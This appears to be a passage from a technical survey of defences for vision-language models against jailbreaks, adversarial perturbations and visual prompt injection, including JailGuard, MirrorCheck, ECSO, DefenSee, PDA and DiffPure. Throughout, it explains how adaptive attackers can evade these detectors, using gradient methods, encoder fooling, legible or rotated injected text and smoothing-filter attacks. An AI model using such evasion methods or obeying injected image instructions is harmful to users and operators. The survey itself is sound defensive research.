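JailGuard runs before the model answers the user, so the model must generate nine answers for an image that passes, eight for the check and one for the user. Each answer took one to two seconds in the tests. A developer with direct access to the model can generate all eight at once in about the time of one answer, but this takes more memory. On MiniGPT-4, the eight variants added 3.95 GB to the model's own 15.68 GB, an increase of about 25%.

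For a commercial model, the main cost is the extra text. Zhang and colleagues estimated 3,600 to 4,000 tokens per check, or about one cent at GPT-3.5 prices. Checking the 100,000 images in the example would therefore cost about $1,000, or roughly $11 for each attack caught. They advise against saving money by generating the eight answers with a much weaker model, because its answers would vary too much even for harmless inputs.

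The other way to save money is to make fewer variants. In the preprint *JAILGUARD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), using four variants instead of eight lowered recall on images from 88.25% to 72.50% and accuracy by 5.30 percentage points. That works out to 63 more missed attacks out of 400 and only 10 fewer false alarms on the 600 harmless inputs. The preprint calls the loss slight, which is fair for text, where recall fell by only about four points, but not for images.

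The effect on recall follows from probability. The table shows the chance that the answers disagree, assuming that an attack succeeds on 90% of edited copies, that one harmless image gets an odd answer on 3% of its edited copies, and that the results for different copies are independent.

| Variants | Attack | Harmless image |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 11% |
| 8 | 57% | 22% |
| 32 | 97% | 62% |

More variants help catch robust attacks, but they also give a harmless image more chances to produce an odd answer. In a test on 200 images, Zhang and colleagues saw recall rise from 60% with two variants to 100% with 32. For most versions of the detector, accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 variants and then fell.

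The measured false alarms do not fit this simple model well. It predicts about half as many false alarms with four variants as with eight, but the rate fell only from about 21% to 19%. This suggests that many false alarms come from inputs whose answers nearly always differ, whatever the edits. Zhang and colleagues found such inputs among the errors. For example, a model asked to suggest names for a group of friends on the messaging app Telegram gives new names each time, even when nobody edits the request. The researchers suggest filtering out such open-ended requests, but the filter would have to recognise them reliably, and an attacker could try to disguise an attack as one.

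### Three ways the fragility assumption fails

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tested JailGuard on two newer VLMs. Half of the inputs were attacks and half were harmless, and both halves included text-only inputs as well as images. The other detectors in the table all use information from inside the model. GradSafe uses its gradients, HiddenDetect uses its internal values, and KCD, one of the paper's own detectors, compares those values with examples of known attacks and harmless inputs.

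| Detector | Model | Accuracy | Attacks caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | LLaVA-1.6 | 76.2% | 86.0% | 35.3% |
| GradSafe | LLaVA-1.6 | 66.5% | 96.9% | 64.9% |
| HiddenDetect | LLaVA-1.6 | 81.6% | 79.9% | 16.8% |
| KCD | LLaVA-1.6 | 92.0% | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| JailGuard | Qwen2.5-VL | 56.1% | 64.1% | 51.9% |
| GradSafe | Qwen2.5-VL | 70.2% | 85.1% | 44.7% |
| HiddenDetect | Qwen2.5-VL | 76.5% | 85.4% | 37.3% |
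| KCD | Qwen2.5-VL | 89.2% | 96.1% | 17.8% |

JailGuard did little better than chance on Qwen2.5-VL. A randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless input only 44.0% of the time, compared with 77.8% on LLaVA-1.6. Harmless inputs to Qwen2.5-VL therefore tended to look slightly more suspicious than attacks, which no choice of threshold could have fixed. The threshold used, 0.025, came from MiniGPT-4, so it may also have suited Qwen2.5-VL poorly.

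The researchers traced the errors to three causes. One is that the attack sometimes succeeds on every variant. For example, when asked how to predict someone's personality from their facial features, the model complied each time, in slightly different words. The answers all covered the same topic, so their divergence was low and JailGuard passed the input.

JailGuard can also miss an attack when a refusal and a compliant answer share a long opening. One attack told the model to begin with a moralising speech, then announce that it would ignore the rules and continue. The model refused one variant and answered another with the same refusal followed by the harmful content.

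Averaging the word vectors hides such a difference. Suppose that both answers start with the same 40 words, and one adds 20 harmful words whose average vector has a similarity of only 0.5 to that of the opening. If the two average vectors have the same length, the similarity between the complete answers is

(40 + 20 × 0.5) / √(40² + 20² + 2 × 40 × 20 × 0.5) ≈ 0.94

That is about as similar as the answers that passed in the three-answer example. By the same formula, visual prompt injection is even harder to detect. If a hidden instruction adds a 20-word advertisement to a correct 100-word answer, the answers with and without the advertisement have a similarity of 0.99. JailGuard would probably pass the image even if the edits removed the advertisement from half of the answers.

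The remaining errors are false alarms on ambiguous harmless images. One example comes from VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people, with questions about them. A user asked the model to read a blurry CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated programs. The model read it as "takrth 1863", "lartc 1863" and "anrth 1863" in three of its answers. The answers were short, so one different word changed the average vector a lot. The researchers also attribute many of the VizWiz false alarms to rotation.

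The comparison is somewhat unfair to JailGuard. The researchers say that their JailGuard setup might be suboptimal, and they don't mention using the rule that flags inputs whose answers are all refusals. That rule would catch the moralising attack if all eight answers contained a refusal phrase. The newer models also consistently refused some of the attacks. Without the rule, each of these counts as a missed attack, even though the user received nothing harmful. KCD also learned from about 2,000 labelled examples, while JailGuard needs only a threshold and a mix of edits.

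But none of this explains the high false alarm rates. The refusal rule can only add alarms, and even on LLaVA-1.6 JailGuard flagged more than a third of the harmless inputs. KCD also works before the model has written any of its answer, and adds only about 4% to the time of a single pass through the model. However, it needs access to the model's internal values, which people using a commercial model through its public interface don't have, while JailGuard needs only the model's answers.

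### Attackers who know about JailGuard

Zhang and colleagues ran only one adaptive test of JailGuard, which used 200 text prompts and no images. It targeted two text mutators that edit the most important sentences more heavily. These mutators score a sentence's importance by how often its words appear in the prompt, so the attacker added harmless sentences full of frequent words to draw the edits away from the attack. Detection fell from 90% to 84% for one mutator and from 84% to 82.5% for the other.

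That test is narrow because the attacker tried only to misdirect the edits, not to make the attack survive them. Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers can hardly adapt to the text mutators because they can't know where a random edit will fall. Xie and colleagues had made a similar argument for random resizing and padding, a defence that EOT later defeated.

An attacker with white-box access to the VLM could use the same tools against JailGuard's image edits. The default mix is public and contains only three kinds of edit, far fewer than BaRT's 25. Rotation and blur have usable gradients, BPDA can handle posterization as it did bit-depth reduction, and EOT can handle the random choice of edits. The attacker may not need a penalty for disagreement, like the one used against feature squeezing, because the answers already agree if the model gives the attacker's answer to all eight copies.

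The attacker still has to control a whole answer on every edited copy, which Sun and colleagues considered much harder than changing one label. One failure among the eight copies can be enough for JailGuard to flag the input. If an attack has a 95% chance of succeeding on each copy, independently of the others, it succeeds on all eight only about 66% of the time, though that may be enough for an attacker who can send several images.

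Attackers may find it easier to evade the detector with readable text, which requires no gradients. JailGuard missed 23% of the attacks that used text on blank images, even though those attacks were not designed to evade it. An attacker could make the letters large enough to stay legible after blurring, or repeat the instruction at several angles so that at least one is upright after the image is rotated.

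## Turning the image into words or a new picture and checking for disagreement

Describing a picture in words discards all of its pixels, whereas JailGuard's altered copies keep most of the original. A defender can generate a new picture from the description and compare it with the original, or give the model the description instead of the picture. A related defence rewords the user's question and leaves the picture unchanged.

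### Drawing the description

Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, check a model's description of an image by having another program draw it. The VLM F describes the incoming image x, a text-to-image generator G (such as Stable Diffusion) draws the description, and an independent image encoder I compares the two pictures:

t = F(x)

x′ = G(t)

S = cosine similarity of I(x) and I(x′)

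The detector raises an alarm if S falls below a threshold τ. In practice it averages S over several encoders.

Suppose a perturbed photograph of a cat makes the VLM write "a red bus on a city street". The generator then draws a bus from that caption. The perturbation is faint and targets the VLM, so a different encoder probably still represents the photograph as a cat, and the similarity between the photograph and the drawing is low. For a clean photograph, the drawing shows a different cat in a different pose, but the encoder should still place the two pictures close together.

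Fares and colleagues decided against comparing the photograph with the sentence directly, though it would be simpler, because models that match pictures to sentences often ignore word order and relations between objects. In their tests, where half the images were attacks, direct comparison was right only 51% to 62% of the time. Asking five VLMs about the same image and looking for disagreement did little better, at 57% to 70%.

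On the VLM BLIP-2, similarity averaged 0.76 for clean images and about 0.52 for attacked ones. Individual scores varied widely. In a test with a single encoder, clean images scored between 0.15 and 0.94, and images from one of the attacks scored between 0.05 and 0.83.

Fares and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. Suppose one threshold catches 90% of attacks and flags 12% of harmless images, while a stricter one catches 75% and flags 2%. They would choose the first, because its difference is 78 points and the second's is 73. If 100 of 100,000 images were attacks, the first threshold would catch 15 more attacks than the second but raise about 10,000 more false alarms. In tests of one attack on four VLMs, the measured false alarm rates were 10% to 17%. The researchers report that the detector stays reliable when 99.9% of the images are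 clean, but they judge this by overall accuracy measures, which do not show how few of the alarms are real.

The table gives the share of correct decisions. The last column is for a version that picks its generator and encoders at random.

| VLM and attack | Feature squeezing | JailGuard | SmoothVLM | MirrorCheck | Random MirrorCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser, transferred perturbation | 56% | 81% | 82% | 96% | 95% |
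| BLIP-2, repeated queries | 61% | 80% | 78% | 92% | 99% |
| LLaVA, white-box | – | 85% | 85% | 82% | 85% |
| OpenFlamingo, white-box | – | 87% | 84% | 81% | 81% |
| MiniGPT-4, transferred perturbation | 54% | 85% | 80% | 66% | 67% |

JailGuard beat MirrorCheck on OpenFlamingo and by a wide margin on MiniGPT-4, although Fares and colleagues say that MirrorCheck consistently outperforms the other detectors. Most figures in the last column also match the best of 15 settings the researchers tried, so they overstate the random version's performance. MiniGPT-4 is difficult because its clean images score only 0.65 on average and its attacked ones 0.56, which leaves little room for a threshold between them.

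The check takes about 15 seconds per image: 0.2 for the description, 5 for the drawing and 10 for the comparison. The researchers say that a faster drawing process would cut the total to 1.2 seconds, but that figure seems to leave out the comparison.

### An attacker who fools the encoder too

Fares and colleagues argue that an attacker faces a contradiction, because the description has to be wrong, yet a picture generated from it has to resemble the original. An attacker couldn't meet both requirements if a person compared the pictures. But the detector compares them with an encoder, and a perturbation can also make the encoder produce similar encodings for the original and the generated picture.

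One of their ordinary attacks apparently did this by accident. On UniDiffuser, the ViT-B/32 encoder gave attacked images an average similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.75 for clean ones. A detector using only that encoder was right 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The attackers had probably used the same encoder to compute the perturbation. The researchers say they use several encoders because of this danger.

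A deliberate attack needs gradients that run from the drawing back to the pixels, and the written description breaks the chain because words change in jumps. The researchers therefore trained a small network, on 34,000 examples, to translate the VLM's internal values into the form that the generator uses. The attacker uses this network for the backward pass of BPDA and handles the random choices with EOT. The attacker minimises

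L(x + δ) + λ · E[ 1 − S(x + δ) ]

where L is low when the VLM gives the target description and the second term rewards a high similarity score.

In the main test, the detector drew its encoders from a collection of ten and added fresh random noise to their weights for each image. With seven or more encoders, it was right over 98% of the time. But the test covered only 10 pairs of images and targets, and each attack ran for 100 steps, less than a tenth of the number that the attack on BaRT's successor needed.

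Accuracy was much lower in a second test, reported in the paper's supplement, in which the attacker knew exactly which encoders the detector used. It was 50% to 55% with one encoder, about what guessing would give, and 75% to 85% with five. But this attack steered the VLM less effectively. The VLM's descriptions scored 0.60 to 0.67 for similarity to the target descriptions, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary attack. Keeping the choice of encoders secret for each image therefore seems to help, but the known-encoder results better show how well the comparison itself withstands attack.

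### An honest description of an injected instruction

MirrorCheck's threat model covers perturbations that make the description wrong, but a readable instruction can leave the description accurate. For example, a photograph of a shop window might include a small sign telling AI models to recommend a certain website. A good description mentions the sign, so the generator draws a shop window with a sign. The two pictures match, and the detector passes the image.

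The same happens if the description omits the sign, because a few small letters hardly affect the similarity score. If the model obeys the sign by adding a link to an otherwise correct description, the generator still draws the shop. Zhu's faint text, which told the model to name the wrong breed, would change the description, but the drawing would still show a dog or a cat.

The model's answer may also contain too little detail to serve as the drawing instruction. If the user asks how many people are in a photograph, the answer "two" gives the generator almost nothing to work from. The defender could request a separate description for the check, but an attack that affects only the answer to the user's question could leave that description unchanged.

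### Giving the model a caption instead of the picture

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents ECSO, a defence against jailbreaks that replaces the picture with a description. It grew out of an experiment with 1,110 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless picture that the model did not need. All five VLMs tested gave harmless answers almost every time without the picture, but four of them did so only about 20% of the time with it. The researchers suspect that image embeddings move the input away from the kind of text used in the language model's safety training.

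The models could still recognise harmful answers. When shown answers from LLaVA-1.5, two of the VLMs sorted the safe from the unsafe with over 95% accuracy. ECSO uses both findings:

1. The VLM answers the request as usual.
2. The same VLM judges whether its answer is harmful. If not, the user gets the answer.
3. If it is harmful, the VLM writes a caption of the image with the user's question in mind.
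4. The VLM answers again from the caption and the question, without the image, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

The table shows the share of LLaVA-1.5's answers that were harmless on eight categories of MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark in which the picture contains the harmful part of a request.

| Picture | No defence | ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| Generated scene | 85.0% | 95.4% |
| Written words | 48.1% | 90.3% |
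| Generated scene with written words | 48.8% | 86.4% |

Gou and colleagues report averages of 31.7% and 32.1% for the undefended model in the last two rows. These do not match their category figures, which average to the 48.1% and 48.8% shown above and are consistent with the improvements they report.

The safety instruction explains some of the gain. On the set of 1,110 requests, ECSO raised harmless answers from about 20% to 91.8%. The undefended model reached 81.9% when it received the same requests as plain text, and removing the picture alone should not improve on that. When the researchers left the picture in for the final step, ECSO still gave harmless answers 85.6% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from the second attempt with a caption and an instruction, and a smaller part came from removing the picture.

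### What a caption loses and what it carries over

A model working from a caption can only answer questions that the caption's writer anticipated. In one example, the user asks about the positions of two elephants. The model answers correctly from a caption written for that question but incorrectly from a general caption, which leaves out their positions.

Average scores on ordinary benchmarks barely show this loss because ECSO rarely captions a harmless image. Depending on the model and the benchmark, it wrongly judged between 0% and 4.6% of harmless inputs to be harmful. On the MMBench benchmark, ECSO captioned 4.2% of the inputs to the VLM ShareGPT4V, and the model's score fell from 66.5 to 66.1 with question-specific captions and to 65.8 with general ones. If the whole loss came from those captioned inputs, accuracy on them fell by roughly 9 and 17 percentage points, respectively. A defender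 who captioned every image as a precaution against injections would face losses of that kind on every request.

ECSO's captions also repeat words written in the image, such as "hack into someone's bank account" in one of the paper's examples. This helps against jailbreaks, because the language model's safety training then applies to the phrase. But an injected request to recommend a website contains nothing harmful, so the VLM would probably judge its own answer safe in step 2 and never write a caption. If it did write one, the caption would turn the pictured instruction into text. VLMs favour text instructions over pictured ones, so captioning could even strengthen the attack, though quotation marks in the caption might reduce the effect.

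Gou and colleagues did not include perturbed images in either of their two safety benchmarks, so their results do not measure how often a perturbation would also corrupt the caption. They acknowledge that ECSO depends heavily on the language model's safety training.

ECSO's effect may depend a good deal on when the captioning runs. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent encoded harmful requests to five frontier VLMs. ECSO made almost no difference to text-only requests, but attaching an unrelated picture lowered the attack's success rate by up to 73 percentage points. The researchers think the image triggers the captioning. They present this as an observation about how the parts interact and do not claim a robust defence.

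### Transcribing parts of the picture separately

A single caption may overlook small print or something in the background. Wang, Fok and Thing (2025), in *DefenSee*, try to avoid this by examining several parts of a picture separately:

1. A method called ScoreCAM makes a heatmap of the regions that most affect a vision model's output. The defence separates these from the regions the model largely ignores, where an attacker might hide something.
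2. U²-Net, a network that finds the main object in a picture, cuts out the foreground.
3. BLIP-2 reads any written text.
4. GPT-4o describes the two sets of heatmap regions and the foreground in words.
5. The protected VLM receives these descriptions, the recognised text and the user's request in one prompt, which tells it to reason step by step about whether they add up to something harmful. It then answers or refuses.

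For example, a user might ask for the steps to carry out the activity shown in a picture. The request is harmless on its own, but the text recognised in the picture may name a crime. The combination is much easier to see when the request and the recognised text appear together as text.

Wang and colleagues tested DefenSee on all 13 categories of MM-SafetyBench. The next table shows attack success on MiniGPT-4. The last column shows the share of 218 harmless questions from the MM-Vet benchmark that MiniGPT-4 and a LLaVA model refused. AdaShield only adds a safety instruction to the prompt, and the table reports results for its fixed version.

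| Defence | Written words | Generated scene | Scene with words | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 47.4% | 48.6% | – |
| ECSO | 41.5% | 45.5% | 42.1% | 3–4% |
| AdaShield | 9.8% | 11.4% | 9.8% | 19–30% |
| DefenSee | 1.70% | 1.58% | 0.92% | 12–14% |

On the LLaVA model, DefenSee cut attack success from around 40% to at most 0.12%. Its refusal rates were 12.16% on one model and 13.76% on the other, but two tables in the paper are inconsistent about which rate belongs to which model. It most often refused questions that needed general knowledge or a longer written answer, at about 20%, and refused under 5% of questions about positions in the picture.

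The ECSO row seems inconsistent with the results of Gou and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from five categories, such as legal and financial advice, which Gou and colleagues left out because even text-only models did badly on them. But ECSO also made little difference to requests about illegal activities, where they had found that it raised the share of harmless answers to images of written words from 22.7% to 96.9%. The scoring may explain this. Wang and colleagues averaged a judgement by GPT-4o with a keyword check, which counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "avoid". A harmless answer without such a phrase therefore counts against the defence. DefenSee's prompt specifies how the model should word its response, so the keyword check probably suits it better.

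It is also unclear how much the image analysis contributes. On scenes with words, attack success under the keyword check was 1.79% with all three modules, 1.90% without the text reader, and 2.26% with only the heatmap or only the foreground step removed. Any two modules did nearly as well as all three, perhaps because GPT-4o already reads text in the regions it describes. AdaShield's fixed instruction removed most of the successful attacks without any image analysis. The DefenSee paper does not report a test of its prompt with one ordinary GPT-4o caption, which would show what the separate regions add.

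DefenSee switches on according to two cut-offs, which Wang and colleagues chose using samples from MM-SafetyBench and MM-Vet, the benchmarks they then tested it on. One cut-off applies to how closely an input resembles known attacks, and the other to how little it resembles known harmless inputs. Wang and colleagues state in one passage that exceeding either cut-off activates the defence, but in another that the input must exceed both. Requiring both would let more attacks through unchecked, so anyone rebuilding DefenSee would need to know which rule produced the results.

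The protected models were also old by December 2025. MiniGPT-4 dates from 2023 and ran on a small language model, Llama 2 7B. GPT-4o, which transcribed the pictures, was far more capable than the models it protected. A defender of a frontier model would not have that advantage, so the 1.70% is weak evidence of how well DefenSee would protect one. The researchers leave perturbations to future work and report no adaptive attack.

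DefenSee takes 6.7 seconds per request on average, compared with 5.2 for the unprotected model and more than 15 for ECSO. Its comparison of recognised text with the user's request could be adapted to detect visual prompt injection, since an instruction in the image that is unrelated to the request is suspicious even if it is harmless. But the existing prompt is designed to detect harm and would need rewriting.

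### Keeping the picture and changing the question

The defence in *PDA* varies the text and leaves the image unchanged. An attacker usually computes a perturbation for a particular question, so the perturbation may not work as well for others. In one example, a perturbed picture makes a VLM choose "jeans" when asked whether jeans or a T-shirt is more prominent. The defence also asks about upper and lower body wear, or the chest and leg areas, and most of the answers point to the T-shirt.

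In the full version, a language model writes five paraphrases of the question and breaks each into three simpler ones, such as whether broth or thin noodles are visible in a picture of soup. The VLM answers all 15. The language model combines each group of three answers into one, and the five results go to a vote:

chosen answer = the y with the highest Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ = y]

where ŷᵢ is the answer from paraphrase i, and the bracket counts 1 if it equals y and 0 otherwise. The language model never sees the image while writing the questions, so a perturbation cannot affect them. This is an advantage over captioning, where the attacked image shapes the description.

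Against attacks with a budget of 2/255, the defence raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 44.5% to 75.4% on VQA-v2 and from 24.8% to 57.0% on ImageNet-D. It also raised accuracy on clean ImageNet-D pictures from 62.5% to 75.8%, so some of the gain under attack comes from better questioning. Captions improved much less. The score for how well a caption fits the picture rose from 0.753 to 0.774 on attacked images, compared with 0.858 for clean images without the defence.

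The researchers also transferred the attacked images to the commercial models GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, where the defence raised accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. They don't report these models' accuracy on unattacked images, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain comes from protection against the attack.

The adaptive test used EOT over the paraphrases, the simpler questions, or both, and accuracy never fell below 53% on ImageNet-D or 70% on VQA-v2. These figures probably overstate the protection, because the attacks seem weak. Using EOT over both lowered accuracy slightly less on each dataset than using it over the paraphrases alone. Raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 lowered the defended accuracy by only 3 points, and Athalye and colleagues list a larger budget that brings little extra success among the signs of a weak attack. The undefended model still answered 39%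 of VQA-v2 questions correctly at 8/255, although the attacker had full access to it.

### Varying the question or varying the image

*PDA* includes a direct comparison with changes to the image, using the same attacks on the same model.

| Defence | ImageNet-D | VQA-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 45% |
| Same question several times, then a vote | 32% | 49% |
| Random changes to the image | 55% | 70% |
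| Varied questions | 57% | 75% |
| Both | 67% | 80% |

Repeating the same question about the same image hardly helps, because the attack affects each answer in much the same way. Changing either the image or the question helps a great deal, and the difference between the two is too small to strongly favour either. Changing the question preserves every detail of the image, but also the whole perturbation. Combining the two methods works best, which makes sense because they fail on partly different inputs.

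The full set of questions takes 15.5 seconds per image, compared with 4.5 seconds without a defence. A faster version takes 5.5 seconds by asking five reworded multiple-choice questions and taking a vote on the answers. It matched the full version on ImageNet-D, at 57%, but reached only 58% on VQA-v2. Using more than five paraphrases rarely helped.

All of these tests measure wrong answers. An injected instruction could do better against varied questions, because an attacker can write one that applies to any question. Nguyen and colleagues also computed perturbations to work across many questions. Readable text stays in the picture for all 15 questions. When the system must choose from a fixed list of answers, the vote would at least discard an added link, since no option contains one. For open questions, a language model merges the VLM's answers into one text. If most of those answers include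 the same link, there is no evident reason the merged text would omit it.

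## Re-rendering the image with a diffusion model

DiffPure adds noise to an image and then has a diffusion model redraw it. This alters the image less than replacing it with a caption, but more than rewording the question, which leaves the image unchanged. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) designed DiffPure for image classifiers in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, and researchers have since used it to process images before they reach VLMs.

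A diffusion model generates a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it a little at a time. DiffPure starts from the incoming image with only some noise added, so the main shapes survive and the model fills in the rest with detail typical of its training pictures.

### How much noise to add

The defender chooses a noise level t* between 0 and 1. The noisy image is

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε, where ε ~ N(0, I)

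Here x is the incoming image and ε is Gaussian noise. The factor α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises, so the image fades while the noise grows.

The table applies this formula with the noise schedule that *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) used to re-test the defence. It assumes that pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in these models. The last column compares the noise with a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 of the full range.

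| t* | Image multiplied by | Standard deviation of noise | Noise ÷ perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 5.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 8.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 20 |

Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 for most tests on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet. At 0.1, the noise at a single pixel is already about five times as large as the perturbation, but it also obscures faint texture and thin strokes.

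Nie and colleagues support the method with two proofs. The first shows that noisy clean images and noisy attacked images, taken as two collections, never become easier to tell apart as t* rises. The second limits how far the redrawn image x̂ can be from the clean one:

‖x̂ − x₀‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(1/α − 1) · C₁ + ½ ln(1/α) · C₂

where x₀ is the clean image, δ is the perturbation, and C₁ and C₂ are constants for a given image size, diffusion model and confidence level. The last two terms grow with the noise. The square root, for example, rises from 0.34 at t* = 0.1 to 1.24 at t* = 0.3. The first term is the full size of the perturbation at every noise level, so this inequality describes the possible damage from redrawing and does not show that redrawing removes the attack. The other proof concerns whole collections and promises nothing about a particular image.

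As expected, the tests showed that accuracy on clean images fell steadily as t* rose, while accuracy on attacked images rose and then fell. The best value of t* was between 0.075 and 0.15, depending on the attack.

### The original results

Nie and colleagues tested 512 images per dataset and measured robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and averaged its gradients over 20 random redrawings.

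| Dataset and budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 67.8% | 40.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 71.2% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | DeiT-S | 73.6% | 43.2% |

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure beat the best adversarially trained classifier without extra training data by more than 5 percentage points. It also did well against varied attacks, because it was not trained for any particular one. In a separate comparison, a classifier trained against perturbations with a per-pixel limit kept 49% accuracy against that kind of attack but only 5% against one that slightly shifts pixels' positions. DiffPure kept 70% accuracy against the first attack and 55% against the second.

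When Nie and colleagues replaced the random redrawing with a deterministic version, clean accuracy hardly changed, but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. They attributed the difference to the protective effect of randomness. This should have raised suspicion, because EOT had already defeated other random defences. Another possible explanation was that the attack was poorly suited to a random defence.

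### Errors in the gradients

Re-rendering an image means running the diffusion model dozens of times. To compute a gradient in the ordinary way, an attacker has to store the intermediate results of every run, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues therefore used the adjoint method, which recovers those results by solving a second equation backwards. The gradient is exact in theory, but the numerical solver introduces errors.

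Lee and Kim calculated gradients using an approximation of the defence that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the whole calculation fits in memory. They combined it with EOT and projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative version of FGSM that keeps the perturbation within a set limit. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's robust accuracy against this attack was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with gradients from the approximation.

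The choice of attack mattered too. Even with the better gradients, AutoAttack left 63.6% accuracy, probably because it is designed mainly for defences without randomness. BPDA, which computes gradients as if the defence did nothing, left 81.5%. That approximation had worked against JPEG compression, but redrawing changes a picture more, so the gradient is less accurate.

Lee and Kim also tested GDMP, a related defence that steers the redrawn image towards the input image to preserve its content. The table shows the accuracy of three versions on CIFAR-10.

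| Guidance towards the incoming image | Clean | Under BPDA | Under PGD with better gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| By squared pixel difference | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| By similarity of local structure | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Guidance raises clean accuracy but weakens protection, because it preserves the perturbation along with the picture's real detail. The loss of protection is evident under the stronger attack but barely detectable under BPDA alone.

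On CIFAR-10, DiffPure did worse in these results than adversarial training, which kept 66% accuracy under PGD with a classifier of the same size. Nie and colleagues had reported a gain from placing DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier, but in Lee and Kim's test this lowered robust accuracy from 69% to 58%. On ImageNet, the two defences were about level, at 38.7% for DiffPure and 39.1% for adversarial training, though the attack ran for only 20 steps instead of 200.

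*ADBM* (2024) reduced the figure for a larger CIFAR-10 classifier to 45.8%, compared with 71.3% in the original work and 51.1% in Lee and Kim's. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, then found mistakes in the software researchers had used to compute full gradients. Some attacks averaged over too few random redrawings. Rounding could also make the backward calculation run the diffusion model at slightly different noise levels from the forward one. For guided defences such as GDMP, the software left out the incoming image's influence through the guidance.

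The last mistake was especially serious for MimicDiffusion, which draws a picture from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance has no usable gradient. Restoring the missing gradients cut robust accuracy from a reported 92% or so to between 26% and 28%, even when the defence took a majority vote over 128 redrawn copies.

Kassis and colleagues also dispute the assumption behind redrawing, which is that the diffusion model will return a natural picture whatever it receives. The diffusion model is itself a neural network with errors that an attacker can exploit. They prove that an attack following accurate gradients through the whole system pushes the diffusion model towards redrawing the image as a picture that the classifier mislabels.

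### One redrawing, ten or a majority

Most early tests redrew the finished attack image once and checked the label. DiffPure adds new random noise each time, so one lucky result can make a successful attack look like a failure. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out that a single test understates the risk from an attacker who can submit the same image again. If each redrawing independently gives the right label 90% of the time, the chance that ten redrawings all do is about 35%.

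Kassis and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful if any of ten redrawings led to a wrong label. They also tested a majority vote over the ten, which suits a defender with enough computing power for the extra work. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for the larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16.

| Evaluation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 71.3% |
| Lee and Kim | 51.1% |
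| *ADBM* | 45.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues, all ten copies must be right | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority of ten | 39.5% |

The 17.2% comes from a harder test than the rows above it, so better gradients explain only part of the drop. Wang and colleagues got 36.9% on the equivalent test with the faulty gradients. The majority vote helps more than it did for the random defences in earlier sections, but the classifier still mislabels about three in five attacked images. On ImageNet, accuracy was 30% to 33% with a majority vote of eight at half the budget.

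### Broad changes that survive the noise

The noise at t* = 0.1 is 5.4 times as large as the perturbation at any one pixel. But the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so its average over a block of 20 by 20 pixels is 20 times smaller, or about 0.27 times the size of a uniform shift of 8/255. Averaging leaves the shift itself unchanged, as it did the uniform pattern in the four-pixel example. The diffusion model can therefore still detect the shift, and is unlikely to remove it because it looks like a change in lighting.

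Kassis and colleagues built an attack around changes of this kind. It passes the image through a series of smoothing filters, with separate weights for every pixel, and uses gradients to find weights that mislead the classifier. They limited the change using LPIPS, which estimates how different two pictures look to a person. They kept it to at most 0.05, which earlier work had found hard to notice, but set no limit on how much any single pixel could change.

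DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10, even with a majority vote over 128 copies, and to 0% on ImageNet with a vote over eight. Adversarial training did not help, with robust accuracy below 1% in a test on CIFAR-10. *TARO* (2026), from a separate group, also measured 0% for a variant of DiffPure under this attack. It reports much better results for its own purifier, but the purifier's designers ran that test themselves and used only 64 images per trial.

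These attacks show that noise protects mainly against fine, scattered changes. Zhu's faint letters are closer to the kind of change that survives the noise. The attacks don't show that every small perturbation can defeat DiffPure, because they have a different limit from the 8/255 budget.

### Choosing the noise for each image

DiffPure applies the same t* to every image, though some perturbations need more noise than others. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, propose DiffCAP, which sets the level separately:

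1. The defence adds a small amount of noise to the image.
2. A VLM's image encoder computes the embedding of the noisy image.
3. The defence compares this embedding with the one from the step before. If their cosine similarity is below a threshold τ, it adds more noise and repeats.
4. Once the similarity reaches τ, a diffusion model redraws the image and the VLM answers from the result.

The rule assumes that a perturbation's effect is unstable. The embedding changes a lot from one step to the next while noise is breaking up the perturbation, then settles. An image whose embedding settles early gets less noise, so it keeps more detail and takes less time to redraw.

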